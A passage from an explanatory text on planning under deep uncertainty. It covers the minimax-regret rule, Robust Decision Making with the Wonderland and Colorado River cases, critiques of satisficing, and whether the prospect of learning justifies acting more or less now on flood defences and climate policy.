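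The sea wall from the previous section shows why. Its regret, in billions, is (x − 2)² if the sea rises slowly and 3(x − 6)² if it rises fast, where x is the height in metres. Between 2 and 6 metres, a higher wall increases the regret in the slow scenario and reduces it in the fast one, so the maximum regret is smallest where the two are equal, at about 4.5 metres. Adding a middle scenario in which the best height is 4 metres doesn't change the chosen height, because the regret in that scenario is small at 4.5 metres. But adding a very fast scenario, with a regret of 3(x − 8)², raises the chosen height to 5.8 metres. A planner who minimised average cost and gave the very fast scenario a weight of 1 per cent would raise the wall by less than 5 centimetres.

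Whoever writes the most extreme scenarios therefore has great influence over the result, perhaps without knowing it. In 2015, National Grid used the regret rule to recommend how much generating capacity Britain should secure for the winter of 2019–20. Zachary found that, of the five main scenarios and 14 minor variants it considered, two minor variants determined the answer of 47.8 gigawatts, one with low demand and one with cold weather. The main scenarios, on which a planning team would probably spend most of its effort, had no effect.

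This made little difference in that case, because weighting all 19 scenarios equally would have given 48.0 gigawatts. Zachary explains that the scenarios were fairly evenly spaced and their regret curves had similar shapes, which a planner can't count on elsewhere. Anderson and Zachary report that in 2021 the government's panel of technical experts was still concerned about how extreme the two scenarios that determined the result were.

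Planners using the regret rule have to decide which scenarios are too implausible to include, and Clarke points out that this brings in a probability threshold. A planner who leaves out an asteroid strike has judged it unlikely enough to ignore. Under this rule, planners argue about whether one or two scenarios belong on the list instead of how to weight all of them. That argument may be easier to have in public, but the recommended policy can change abruptly when a scenario crosses the threshold.

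The limit of n + 1 scenarios doesn't apply when the planner has to accept or reject whole projects. Anderson and Zachary give an example with three projects and five scenarios in which the planner should build nothing, but removing any one scenario changes the decision. A planner can test whether the decision depends on any single scenario by leaving out each one in turn.

They also propose a compromise for planners who partly agree on the odds, for example that an extreme scenario is less likely than the main scenario it is based on. The planner finds each option's highest average cost under any odds consistent with what everyone accepts, then chooses the option for which that figure is lowest. For odds between the two glaciologists' estimates of one in twenty and one in two, the highest average cost is 60 billion for small works, 40 billion for medium and 49.5 billion for large. The council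 can therefore build medium works, even under the worst-case rule, without deciding which glaciologist is right. However, it may later reverse itself, as in the example of the reserve land.

### Climate policy when people disagree about the discount rate

A discount rate is the yearly rate at which a planner marks down future costs. Economists disagree about the right rate for climate policy, partly because they can't predict economic growth and partly because they differ over what people owe to later generations. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy With Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) uses the regret rule to choose a policy without settling either question.

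They combine six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1 to 7 per cent, which gives 42 possible states of the world. In their simplified version, the climate models differ only in how much the world warms per tonne of carbon emitted. They compare 43 policies. One makes no emissions cuts, and each of the others is the best path of cuts for one of the 42 states.

They repeated the exercise with nine combinations of assumptions about the cost of cuts and the damage from warming. In all nine, the regret rule led to a policy designed for a 2 per cent discount rate. In seven of them, peak warming stayed below 2°C even if the most sensitive climate model was right. With the middle assumptions, the chosen policy is the best one for a climate model called IPSL at 2 per cent. These are the highest regrets, in the study's own units, of policies designed for the same model at other rates:

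| Discount rate the policy was designed for | Highest regret |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.505 |
| 2% | 0.273 |
| 3% | 0.919 |
| 4% | 1.812 |
| 7% | 5.128 |
| No cuts at all | 44.201 |

Designing the policy for too high a rate is a much worse mistake than designing it for too low a rate. The 2 per cent policy has its largest regret (0.273) when the right rate is 1 per cent and the climate is most sensitive, because its cuts are too small. Its regret is almost as large (0.270) when the right rate is 4 per cent and the climate is least sensitive, because its cuts are then too large.

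The result therefore depends heavily on the low end of the range. According to the study's table of regrets for the middle assumptions, removing 5, 6 and 7 per cent from the list would leave the choice unchanged, but removing 1 per cent would shift it to a policy designed for 3 per cent. DeCanio and colleagues chose 1 per cent as their lowest rate partly because their model has no solution at zero, a rate some economists have defended.

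They argue that the rule could help people with incompatible values to agree, since it limits how bad the policy can look from anyone's point of view. But how large regret can get depends on the discount rate. Someone who discounts at 7 per cent gives the distant future so little weight that even doing nothing has a regret of no more than 0.1. For someone who discounts at 1 per cent, the regret from doing nothing can be as high as 44. Choosing by the highest regret therefore gives much more influence to people with low discount rates. Some readers will think that is right, but it is an ethical position that needs its own defence.

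The study also leaves out learning, because its planner commits to a whole path of cuts at the start. Apart from doing nothing, every policy it compares is the best plan for one particular state. DeCanio and colleagues limited the list to these policies to keep the calculation manageable. The same restriction would have removed medium works from the flood table, so a path outside their list might have a highest regret below 0.273.

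## Looking for a policy that does well enough in many futures

DeCanio and colleagues settled their list of 43 policies before they compared any of them. In Robust Decision Making, the method that Lempert and colleagues set out in 2003, analysts expect the first policies they try to fail and use the failures to design better ones. They work through five steps:

1. Propose one or more near-term policies.
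2. Run each policy through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures.
3. Search for the conditions in which each policy fails.
4. Amend the policies to cope with those conditions, and test them again.
5. When nobody can remove the remaining failures, show the decision makers what they would be betting on.

A future here is a scenario written as a list of numbers, such as the rate of economic growth and the cost of cutting pollution. Lempert and colleagues count a future as plausible if no available information refutes it. They advise analysts to include doubtful futures, because analysts can remove an absurd one later but can't test a policy against one they left out. They define a robust policy as one with small regret over a wide range of futures, judged by the different values of the people concerned. It doesn't have to be the best policy in any of them.

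Scenario planners write their scenarios first and then look for a policy. This method instead identifies the important scenarios in its third step. In *Despite Deep Scientific Uncertainty, Long-Term Problems Can Be Tackled*, Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2006) describe groups of futures in which their first policy was vulnerable, which they used to improve it. Each scenario found this way is included because a policy fails in it, which partly answers the complaint that any three or four stories are an arbitrary selection.

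### Agreeing on an action without agreeing on a forecast

Lempert and colleagues point out that conventional analysis, which requires people to agree on a model and probabilities first, can end in gridlock when they don't. In Robust Decision Making, analysts instead start with an action and ask what would have to be true for it to be a mistake. This lets people with different forecasts support the same action for different reasons.

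In the flood city, the families on the low ground and the taxpayers on the hill might both accept medium works without agreeing about what the sea will do. They would still have to agree on which futures to test, which works to consider and how much loss is acceptable.

*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022), a philosophical assessment of the method, describes a 2000 study in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for clean technology, and a combination of the two under 1,611 sets of assumptions. They mapped which policy was better against two disputed probabilities: the chance of serious climate damage, and the chance that the economy departs from textbook assumptions about learning and returns to scale. The combination was better whenever both probabilities were moderate or large, so people could accept it without settling on a figure for either.

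### A century of growth and pollution

The main case in the 2003 book is about what the world should do in the near term to keep economic growth from ruining the environment over the twenty-first century. Lempert and colleagues adapted a simple simulation called Wonderland, which tracks the economy, population and environment of two regions, the North (the rich countries in the OECD) and the South (everyone else).

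Pollution in the model grows with population and wealth. Innovation reduces the pollution from each unit of output, at a speed called the decoupling rate. If pollution passes a certain threshold, the environment can support fewer people, but nobody knows where the threshold is until the damage appears. The leaders at that time then choose whatever policy suits their own goals. The model has 43 inputs.

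Lempert and colleagues judged the results by four measures, to represent people with different values. Each measure is an average yearly improvement in output per person and length of life, with less weight given to distant years. Two measures cover only the North and two cover the world, and one measure in each pair also includes the state of the environment. On the world measure without the environment, the twentieth century scores 2.1 per cent, while the 1930s and 1940s would score less than 1 per cent. A regret of one point is roughly the difference between the actual twentieth century and a hundred years like those two decades.

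They began with 16 fixed policies, which raised the decoupling rate by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in each region. When these failed, they tried policies that adjust each year. These are the five policies the book discusses most:

| Policy | Near-term action | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stay the Course | Nothing extra | Growth outpaces decoupling |
| Slight Speed-Up | Raise decoupling by 1 point in both regions | Growth outpaces decoupling by more than the policy can make up |
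| Crash Effort | Raise decoupling by 2 points in the North and 4 in the South | Decoupling would have kept up anyway, so the effort is wasted |
| No Increase | From 2010, make decoupling keep pace with growth, whatever the cost | Faster decoupling is very expensive |
| Safety Valve | Pursue the same goal, but spend no more than 1 per cent of GDP in either region | 51 of the 2,278 futures tested |

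Lempert and colleagues tested the Slight Speed-Up policy in versions of three published scenarios, in which the world carries on much as before, slides into social breakdown or changes its values. The policy had little or no regret in any of them by any of the four measures, so it would have passed an ordinary scenario exercise. But it failed badly when they made small changes to the assumptions behind the breakdown scenario. They then used a computer search and found that each of the 16 fixed policies had very large regret in a wide range of futures by at least one measure.

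No Increase also looked robust at first. A computer search for its worst future started from 500 random points and moved towards higher regret. In the worst future it found, the South's economy would grow by 7.5 per cent a year if left alone, the environment can absorb a lot of pollution, and faster decoupling in the South costs about ten times as much as in the past. No Increase still enforces its target, which ruins the South's economy. It scores −7 on the world measure that includes the environment, while a policy with a target only for the North scores 6, so the regret is 13 points.

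Safety Valve avoids this by relaxing the target when the cost gets too high, but it does badly in a future where faster decoupling is again expensive and people are very sensitive to environmental damage. Pollution grows, epidemics kill much of the South's population, and its future leaders don't care about health. Safety Valve scores −10 in that future, and even the best policy in the model scores −2. Lempert and colleagues suggest that public health programmes or better environmental monitoring might help, but Wonderland can't represent either.

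They then stopped amending the policy and turned to probabilities. Across a sample of 2,278 futures, Safety Valve had a regret of more than 2 points in 51. The best alternative for those 51 has looser targets but enforces them whatever the cost. This alternative does better than Safety Valve on average only if each of the 51 futures is nearly ten times as likely as each of the others, for a combined probability of roughly 18 per cent. Decision makers can debate that one figure without assigning a probability to every input.

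Lempert and his coauthors also asked colleagues at RAND, standing in for the public, to think of surprises that might defeat the policy. Their suggestions included a leap in technology, a global epidemic, and a generation that lives in virtual worlds and cares about nothing familiar to us. The leap in technology, which makes early action less necessary, reduced the factor from ten to five, which corresponds to a combined chance of about 12 per cent.

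The book makes no policy recommendations from this case because Wonderland has too few policy options and nobody with a real stake in the decision took part.

### The threshold does much of the work

A regret limit of 2 points is generous. Safety Valve could fall short of the best policy by nearly twice the book's own benchmark, the gap between the twentieth century and a hundred years like the 1930s and 1940s, without counting as a failure. With a limit of 1 point, it would probably have failed in more than 51 futures.

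The flood table shows how sensitive the choice can be. Suppose the council accepts any works whose total cost stays under a ceiling in both scenarios:

| Ceiling (billions) | Works that pass |
|---|---|
| 60 | Medium and large |
| 52 | Large only |
| 45 | None |

At a ceiling of 52 billion, medium works exceed it by 3 billion, but the engineers' estimate of what a fast rise would cost over a century is surely not accurate to within 3 billion. A council that keeps lowering its ceiling until only one option is left will choose the same option as it would under the worst-case rule.

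If the council instead accepts no more than 20 billion of regret in either scenario, only medium works qualify. Two councils could both say they want works that do well enough however fast the sea rises, but build different works because they define "well enough" differently.

Some thresholds reflect an actual limit, such as the most a city can borrow or the minimum water supply set by law. When a threshold is only a convenient round figure, the planner should repeat the analysis with several other values and report those at which the preferred policy changes.

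### Planning for the Colorado River

Nearly 40 million people in the American Southwest depend on water from the Colorado River, which also irrigates more than 4.5 million acres. The US Bureau of Reclamation, a federal agency, manages the river with the seven states that share it. In 2010 they began a study of supply and demand up to 2060, using Robust Decision Making to organise the search for weaknesses and remedies.

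The analysts combined many possible records of river flow with six projections of demand and two sets of operating rules, which gave 23,508 futures. Their two main tests were whether the upper states sent at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year downstream, averaged over any ten years (an acre-foot is about 1,233 cubic metres), and whether the water level in Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, stayed above 1,000 feet.

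Existing management failed these tests in many futures. The lower states were vulnerable if the long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow also averaged below 13 million during an eight-year drought. The historical record already contained such conditions.

The planners then compared four packages of measures, such as water conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination:

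| Package | Contents | Performance when the river's flow declines |
|---|---|---|
| A | Everything in B or C | Fewest years with Lake Mead critically low, at 5.5 to 7.5 billion dollars a year |
| B | Measures chosen for reliable supply | Similar to A |
| C | Measures chosen for the environment | More years with the lake critically low, at 4.75 to 5.25 billion dollars a year |
| D | Only the measures in both B and C | Lower cost, but less protection |

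Package D contains the actions both camps wanted, so it was the easiest to agree on. A list of shared actions can leave out something essential, as Dakota's chairs showed. The analysts tested Package D in the same futures as the other packages, so they could see how much less protection it provided.

Every package let the states add measures over time instead of building everything immediately. In the simulations, managers added the next measure on the list only when the two main reservoirs, or the river's flow over the previous five years, fell below set levels. After the study, the states and the bureau went ahead with the measures they were least likely to regret and left the more expensive or disputed ones for later.

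A 2015 extension of the analysis quantified this sequence. If the river stayed about as dry as it had recently been, managers would need measures totalling 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030. They would need to go beyond 3.6 million in the following decade only if the evidence by 2030 pointed to a severe decline. The extension also found that the measures on the list would probably be inadequate if the chance of a severe decline was as high as 30 per cent. The states would then need more drastic measures, such as water markets or new technology.

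Regret was highest when managers built everything at once and the river was full, or built nothing and the river was low. Adding measures as needed was more robust because it avoided both extremes, but managers still built too little in the driest futures and too much in the wettest.

Some loss of this kind is unavoidable. Analysts sometimes use a many-objective search, in which a computer looks for policies with the best available trade-offs between goals such as cost and reliability. If the search uses a single reference scenario and finds the true best policies, no policy chosen for robustness can improve on them in that scenario. A search across many scenarios together will usually find policies that do worse in the reference scenario but avoid disasters in others. For the flood city, the loss from choosing medium works is their regret of 15 billion.

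### Whether the method improves decisions

Lima's water utility, SEDAPAL, used the method to decide how to carry out a long-term master plan. *Robust decision-making in the water sector* (Kalra, Groves and colleagues, 2015) reports that the analysis helped the utility win support from the agencies that regulate it and approve its budget. It also let the utility postpone lower-priority investments until it knew more about climate and demand. The World Bank adds that the utility could begin "no-regret" projects straight away.

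If this is right, the method changed both the order of investment and the politics around it. But the evidence comes from the people who did the study and the bank that published it, and they can't say what the utility would have done after a conventional analysis.

It is harder still to show that the decisions were better. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that policies chosen this way are meant to work over many decades, and the method is too new for anyone to have seen the results. The evaluations they cite cover how people use and perceive the tools today. There is plenty of evidence that conventional forecasting fails under deep uncertainty, but that evidence would support many other alternatives equally well. Mogensen and Thorstad conclude that the case for preferring robust, good-enough policies has to rest mainly on argument, and they examine two challenges to it.

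### Whether robustness relies on hidden probabilities

Mogensen and Thorstad think the method is motivated by a reasonable worry that a policy that is best under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under another that fits the evidence just as well. But calling one policy more robust than another means claiming that it does well in more futures, or under more sets of probabilities. That requires deciding how much each one counts, which looks very much like giving it a probability.

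The 2003 case has this problem too. Safety Valve failed in about 2 per cent of the futures, but that share depends on how the analysts drew the sample. They spread it evenly over the ranges they had chosen for the inputs, and the share would probably have been different if they had allowed for even more expensive pollution cuts. Splitting one future into several would also change the share, just as splitting the fast scenario changed the odds when the flood city weighted its scenarios equally.

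Some forerunners of the method used probabilities openly. Under a rule that Starr proposed in 1966, which RAND researchers cite as an inspiration, the planner treats every possible set of probabilities as equally likely and picks the policy that is best under the largest share of them. But those sets can be averaged into a single set. If the council treats every value between the two glaciologists' estimates of the probability of a fast rise as equally likely, its own estimate is the average, 27.5 per cent. It could then simply minimise average cost, which the method was supposed to avoid.

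Mogensen and Thorstad reply that averaging makes sense if one of those values is correct and the council doesn't know which. But some philosophers hold that the evidence can be too thin for any single value to be correct, and that a reasonable person would then keep the whole range in mind. On this view, a policy's share of the range is a measure of size, like a county's share of a country's land, and not a probability.

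Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this answer to the objection works. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that correct probabilities exist. Analysts also usually count futures rather than sets of probabilities, and exactly one future will happen. Counting futures equally has the same effect as giving them all equal probabilities, and Mogensen and Thorstad find the objection harder to answer in that form.

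If a policy passes in every future, nobody needs to count the futures in which it passes. But the decision then depends on the most extreme futures on the list, as it does under the worst-case rule. When every policy fails somewhere, analysts can report, as Lempert and colleagues did, how much more likely the failures would have to be to change the choice. Their calculation still assumed probabilities, because it gave equal weight to all the futures within each group, but it let other people see and change them.

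### Why accept "good enough"?

Herbert Simon used "satisficing" to mean looking at options one at a time and stopping at the first that is good enough. This can be sensible because searching takes effort, but the flood city's council already has all its options in a table. It could choose the works that are best over the widest range of odds, as Starr's rule does, instead of the works that are acceptable over the widest range.

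Mogensen and Thorstad answer by comparing the rules to voting systems, with each possible probability of a fast rise as a voter. Under Starr's rule, each probability counts as a vote for only the option that does best under it. Under the good-enough rule, it counts as a vote for every option that does acceptably well, as in approval voting. When people can vote only for their favourite, two similar candidates can split their supporters and let a third win.

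This can happen in the flood city. Suppose the engineers replace medium works with two similar designs. Design A costs 24 billion if the sea rises slowly and 57 billion if it rises fast, and design B costs 26 and 53 billion. The odds of a fast rise could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent. For each option, the table gives the share of that range in which it is the cheapest on average, and the share in which its average cost is no more than 45 billion.

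| Option | Cheapest | Acceptable | Cheapest, after the split | Acceptable, after the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small works | 21% | 35% | 21% | 35% |
| Medium works | 41% | 67% | – | – |
| Medium, design A | – | – | 12% | 64% |
| Medium, design B | – | – | 32% | 70% |
| Large works | 38% | 50% | 35% | 50% |

When only favourites count, medium works win before the split and large works win after it, but a medium design wins both times if every acceptable option counts. This matters in planning because engineers can divide almost any policy into several versions. The result still depends heavily on the ceiling. If the council accepts an average cost of up to 50 billion, large works are acceptable whatever the odds, and they win.

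The protection against vote-splitting also depends on a fixed threshold. If "acceptable" means "low in regret", a new option can make an acceptable policy unacceptable, as relocation did for the flood city under the regret rule. Mogensen and Thorstad therefore reject the regret-based definition that RAND researchers normally use. They add that regret is a poor way to recognise a catastrophe, because if the planet became uninhabitable and nobody could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret.

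Lempert and colleagues prefer regret because policymakers don't want their choices to look foolish later compared with the alternatives they had. Another, practical reason is that a fixed threshold can hide differences between policies. In Safety Valve's worst future, the best available score is −2 and Safety Valve's is −10. Both policies would fail any fixed threshold above −2, even though their scores differ by 8 points. A planner who wants to avoid catastrophe but also cares how bad things get might reasonably report both regret and whether each policy meets a threshold.

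A good-enough rule can still exclude wasteful policies. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating the threshold as a minimum and choosing between the policies that pass on other grounds, for example by dropping any policy that another one beats in every future. With a ceiling of 60 billion in both scenarios, that test wouldn't settle the flood city's choice, because medium works are cheaper in one scenario and large works are cheaper in the other.

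Their most serious doubt is that approval voting may not be the best system, since others need no threshold. The council could instead compare the original three options in pairs. Medium works are cheaper on average than small works at 79 per cent of the odds and cheaper than large works at 63 per cent, so they win both comparisons without anyone having to set a threshold. These results don't form a cycle, although pairwise votes can, as the regret comparisons did.

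## Acting now or waiting to learn

Medium works do best in most of these comparisons, but a council member may still ask why the city should commit now, when tide gauges will show in ten years how fast the sea is rising. In this "wait and see" argument, which is common in climate policy, the prospect of learning is a reason to do less today.

To check the argument, a planner works out the best first step twice, once assuming the city will learn which scenario is true before it acts again, and once assuming it won't. The costs and odds are the same both times, so any difference between the two first steps comes from the prospect of learning.

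### Damage and spending that nobody can undo

Economists first studied this as a question about land. A developer can build in a wild valley now or later, but nobody can turn the buildings back into wilderness, and people may value wilderness more in the future. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, found that a planner who ignores the chance of learning more will be too ready to build. If the valley is still wild when new evidence arrives, the planner can use that evidence to decide whether to build. The same reasoning favours cutting pollution early.

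Money spent on building a power station also can't be recovered, and in this case the irreversibility favours delay. Webster (2000), in *The Curious Role of “Learning” in Climate Policy*, lists economists on both sides, who apply the same form of argument either to irreversible damage or to irreversible spending.

Doing nothing can be irreversible too. *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) gives the example of a lake polluted by sewage. After the sewage stops, the trout may never return, because another species has taken their place. A town that builds a treatment plant and then learns that the lake was never in danger can go back to polluting it, but won't recover the cost of the plant.

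*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) reports a laboratory experiment that found strong support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will take a less irreversible position today. The result doesn't help a planner determine which position is less irreversible when both the damage and the spending are permanent.

### A case where learning means doing less

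Suppose the national government is equally likely to require the flood city to raise 10 kilometres of waterfront road within twenty years or to require none. Raising x kilometres in either decade costs x²/2 million. The cost per kilometre rises with the length raised in that decade because a longer stretch needs extra crews at higher pay.

If the city won't hear the decision until the deadline, it has to raise all 10 kilometres in case the government requires them. The cheapest way is to raise 5 kilometres in each decade, which costs 25 million.

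If it will hear after ten years, it can raise x kilometres now and the rest only if necessary. The average cost is then

x²/2 + ½ × (10 − x)²/2,

which is lowest when x = ½(10 − x), or about 3.3 kilometres. The prospect of learning reduces the first step by a third, but not to zero. A city that did nothing for ten years would have an even chance of a 50 million bill. That averages 25 million, so it would gain nothing from learning.

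| What the city expects | Best first step (km) | Average cost (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| It must raise exactly 5 km | 2.5 | 6.25 |
| 0 or 10 km, and it learns which after ten years | 3.3 | 16.7 |
| 0 or 10 km, and it learns which at the deadline | 5 | 25 |

Advocates of early action can correctly say that uncertainty increases the first step from 2.5 to 3.3 kilometres, and advocates of waiting can correctly say that learning reduces it from 5 to 3.3, because they are using different baselines. Ha-Duong and colleagues found a larger early emission cut by comparing an uncertain ceiling with a known one, so their result doesn't show the effect of learning.

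The city could also plan as if it would never learn what the government will require, then revise the plan when it finds out. It would raise 5 kilometres, stop if the government required none, and pay 18.75 million on average. Most of the saving therefore comes from being willing to stop, and only about 2 million comes from choosing the first step in the expectation of learning more.

### A case where learning means doing more

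Now suppose the city owns the only site where it could build a harbour barrier. Keeping the site free costs 10 billion, because a developer would pay that much for it today. Building the barrier later would cost 40 billion and prevent a loss of 100 billion that has a 30 per cent chance of occurring.

If the city won't learn any more before it has to build, the barrier isn't worthwhile, since it would cost 40 billion to prevent an average loss of 30 billion. The city should therefore sell the site. If it will learn first, it can avoid building unless the loss is coming. It then has a 30 per cent chance of gaining 60 billion after paying for the barrier, which is worth 18 billion on average. That is more than the 10 billion it gives up by not selling, so it should keep the site.

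Here the prospect of learning is a reason to spend more now, and it changes the decision when the chance of the loss is between about 17 and 50 per cent. Below that range the city should sell the site even if it will learn more later, and above it the city should keep the site even if it won't. Ignoring the prospect of learning is also a worse mistake here than in the road example, because the city would sell the site and couldn't correct that decision later.

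Environmental economists use the term quasi-option value for the benefit of learning when the city keeps its choice open. For the site it is 18 billion, because the chance to build is worth 18 billion to a city that will learn and nothing to one that won't. The economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, who applied the theory of financial options to investment, use a different measure, option value. Traeger (2013) explains in *What's the Option?* that this is the gain over the best choice open to someone who must decide now or never. A city in that position would sell for 10 billion, so the option value is 18 billion minus 10 billion, or 8 billion.

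Both measures support keeping the site, but the planner needs to know which one an analyst has reported. The 8 billion already subtracts the 10 billion from the lost sale, so a planner who subtracts it again will sell by mistake. A positive quasi-option value doesn't prove that waiting is best. If the developer offered 20 billion, the value of learning would still be 18 billion, but the city should sell.

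### What determines the direction

The first step affects the value of later information differently in the two cases. Information about the loss is worth 18 billion if the city has kept the site and nothing if it has sold it. Information about the road is worth 25 million if the city has raised none of it, but only 6.25 million if it has raised 5 kilometres. In Fisher and Hanemann's analysis, learning strengthens the case for whichever first step makes later information more valuable.

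Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, gives a more general test. A planner takes a first step x, receives some evidence, and acts again. Let J(x, q) be the best average benefit the planner can then expect, where q is the set of probabilities the planner holds after seeing the evidence. The slope of J with respect to x is the benefit of slightly increasing the first step. Epstein proves, for well-behaved problems, that:

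- if the slope is a convex function of q, better evidence raises the best first step or leaves it unchanged;
- if the slope is concave, better evidence lowers it or leaves it unchanged;
- if the slope is neither, better evidence can move it either way.

The city now gives the loss a 30 per cent chance. Conclusive evidence will move that probability to 0 or 100 per cent, although the average is still 30. The option to build on the site is worth nothing at 30 per cent and 60 billion at 100 per cent. Better evidence therefore raises the site's average value by spreading out the probabilities, because the value is a convex function of the probability.

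The opposite is true of the road. Raising an extra kilometre now reduces expected later costs as long as there is any chance that the government will require it, because the city would then have to finish the job. If conclusive news ruled out that requirement, the extra kilometre would save nothing. The possibility of such news therefore lowers the average value of starting early.

In Epstein's examples, expecting better information can justify doing either more or less now. If better evidence is coming, a planner who can pave over farmland but never restore it should pave less, and a producer who can order machines cheaply now or at a higher price later should order fewer now. But a firm that has to buy all its machines before hiring workers may buy more or fewer, depending partly on how easily workers can replace machines. A saver who expects to learn more about investment returns has one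 reason to save more, to make use of the information, and one to save less, because better investments will make the future easier to pay for. The second reason is stronger if the saver is very averse to risk, and the two cancel out at one intermediate level of risk aversion.

Economists disagree about how often learning favours the less flexible choice. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that it seldom does in practice. They point out that Epstein's condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a problem that doesn't meet it may still favour flexibility. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists had recognised, but not when people are reluctant to move consumption from one period to another. The very risk-averse saver in Epstein's example is one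 such person, so the exception may not be rare.

### When learning makes no difference

Webster identifies a condition under which the prospect of learning has no effect on the first step. Let x be the first step, y the later action and s the scenario. Suppose the first step doesn't change the marginal cost of the later action, meaning the cost of doing slightly more of it. The total cost can then be split into two parts:

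A(x, s) + B(y, s).

The average cost is the average of A(x, s) plus a term for the later action. If the planner will learn s before choosing y, that term is the average of the lowest B(y, s) in each scenario. If not, it is the lowest average of B(y, s) that a single y can achieve. The two terms usually differ, but neither contains x, so the best first step is the same in both cases. The condition for splitting the total cost C into A and B this way is ∂²C/∂x∂y = 0. The result also requires that the first step leave the same later actions available, which selling the barrier site doesn't.

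The best first step can still differ between scenarios. Suppose the city puts sand on its beaches this decade, and storms will wash it all away before the next. With x million tonnes of sand, the cost above the unavoidable minimum is (x − 2)² million if the sea rises slowly and (x − 6)² million if it rises fast. The best amount is therefore 2 million tonnes in the slow scenario and 6 million in the fast one. At even odds the city should use 4 million tonnes, even if it will learn in ten years how fast the sea is rising, because the sand will be gone by then. Knowing today would save it 4 million on average, which is the value of perfect information.

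Damage can be permanent and still meet the condition. A tonne of carbon dioxide emitted today may warm the planet for centuries, and a planner should count all of that harm. But if emitting it doesn't change the harm from a tonne emitted in 2050 or the cost of avoiding that later emission, the prospect of learning is no reason to emit more or less today.

Webster tested the effect in MIT's Integrated Global System Model, which combines a climate model with a model of the world economy. The industrialised countries choose a limit on the growth of their emissions for 2010–2019, and then another for 2020–2100. When they make the first choice, they don't know the climate sensitivity, how quickly the oceans take up heat and carbon, or how much damage warming will do. Webster compared a version in which they learn all three before the second choice with one in which they learn nothing.

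Learning had a large effect on the second choice. At the outset, there was an 80 per cent chance that the countries would emit more than they would have without learning, and a 14 per cent chance that they would emit less. But the best first step was to set no limit on emissions, with or without learning. Learning still almost never changed the best first step when Webster tried discount rates from 0 to 10 per cent or lengthened the first period to 40 years. In one of the rare exceptions, he had to assume an 85 per cent chance of a sensitive climate, an 85 per cent chance of slow oceans, and at least a 95 per cent chance of high damage, which was far from what experts believed.

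This test can't show whether learning favours doing less, because the first step was already to set no limits. Webster's second check is more convincing. He fitted simple cost formulas to the model and calculated that learning would change the best first step by only about a tenth of one per cent. Over the relevant range, damage in the model rises almost in proportion to the carbon dioxide in the air, so early emissions hardly alter the harm from later ones. Early inaction does leave countries with equipment that is hard to convert, but that effect was also small.

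He then added a stronger link between the periods by letting early limits make cheap clean technology more likely. With this link, the prospect of learning changed how much the countries should cut emissions at the start. When high damage was moderately likely, they should cut more if they were going to learn than if they were not, because their main regret would be discovering high damage after doing too little. When high damage was very likely, the prospect of learning meant they should cut less, because their main regret would be discovering low damage after spending too much.

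Webster concluded that climate models of the time were inadequate for judging whether learning matters because they left out interactions that could make it matter, such as a shift in ocean currents. The inertia in Ha-Duong and colleagues' model is also an interaction, because cutting emissions this year makes a deeper cut next year cheaper.

### What "wait and see" assumes

The examples so far assume that conclusive evidence will arrive in time, whatever the city does. Models often make the same assumption. *Sequential Climate Decisions Under Uncertainty*, by Valverde, Jacoby and Kaufman, describes an earlier study in which governments find out in 2020 whether climate damage will be low, moderate or high. In the paper's own model, governments know by 2010 how the climate responds to emissions. Both dates have passed, and in 2026 Gasser and colleagues still needed 600 states of the world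 to represent the uncertainty.

Doubt about when the evidence will arrive is a reason for more early action on the road and less on the barrier. If there is only a 50 per cent chance that it will arrive in time, the best first step on the road rises from 3.3 to 4.3 kilometres. The chance to build the barrier is then worth only 9 billion, so the city should sell the site.

A government can also break a limit while it waits. *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach* (Yohe, 1997) models governments that learn by 2020 which of two sets of limits on warming they must respect. Both sets restrict the speed of warming to 0.2°C a decade, but the stricter one begins to tighten that restriction after 0.5°C of further warming and the looser one after 1.5°C. Aiming for the stricter limits until 2020 is the cheaper hedge if the chance that they will apply is more than about 11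 per cent. Yohe attributes this to the restriction on speed, which takes effect early. He used a simple model and offers the result as a hypothesis to be tested with more detailed models.

Waiting doesn't always produce evidence. Webster distinguishes learning that comes with time from learning by observing the results of earlier actions, and from learning that somebody has to pay for, such as research. Suppose a new floating barrier in the city's harbour would cost 40 billion and has a 30 per cent chance of working, in which case it would prevent an otherwise certain loss of 100 billion. A trial section costing 10 billion would show whether it works. By the same calculation as for the site, the trial would bring an average gain of 18 billion before its own cost, but the city would learn nothing by waiting without a trial.

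A trial can itself be irreversible. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* considers the release of genetically modified organisms when only an irreversible commitment yields new information. The usual reason for waiting, to learn before committing, can then disappear. This argument is a stronger form of Manski's warning about deferring to the status quo.

The evidence may also be wrong. Suppose the city gets a forecast of whether the 100 billion loss will happen, and the forecast is equally reliable either way. If it is right 80 per cent of the time, the chance to build is worth 8.8 billion, less than the developer's offer. The city should keep the site only if the forecast is right at least about 83 per cent of the time.

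Some long-run quantities may never be known exactly, and Labriet and colleagues cite an argument that climate sensitivity is one of them. One reason is that climate sensitivity describes the warming that remains after the oceans have caught up, which takes centuries. Chichilnisky and Heal (1993) point out in *Global Environmental Risks* that doctors can estimate a health risk from many patients, but there is only one global climate, so nobody can observe how often a given change occurs. According to the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved.

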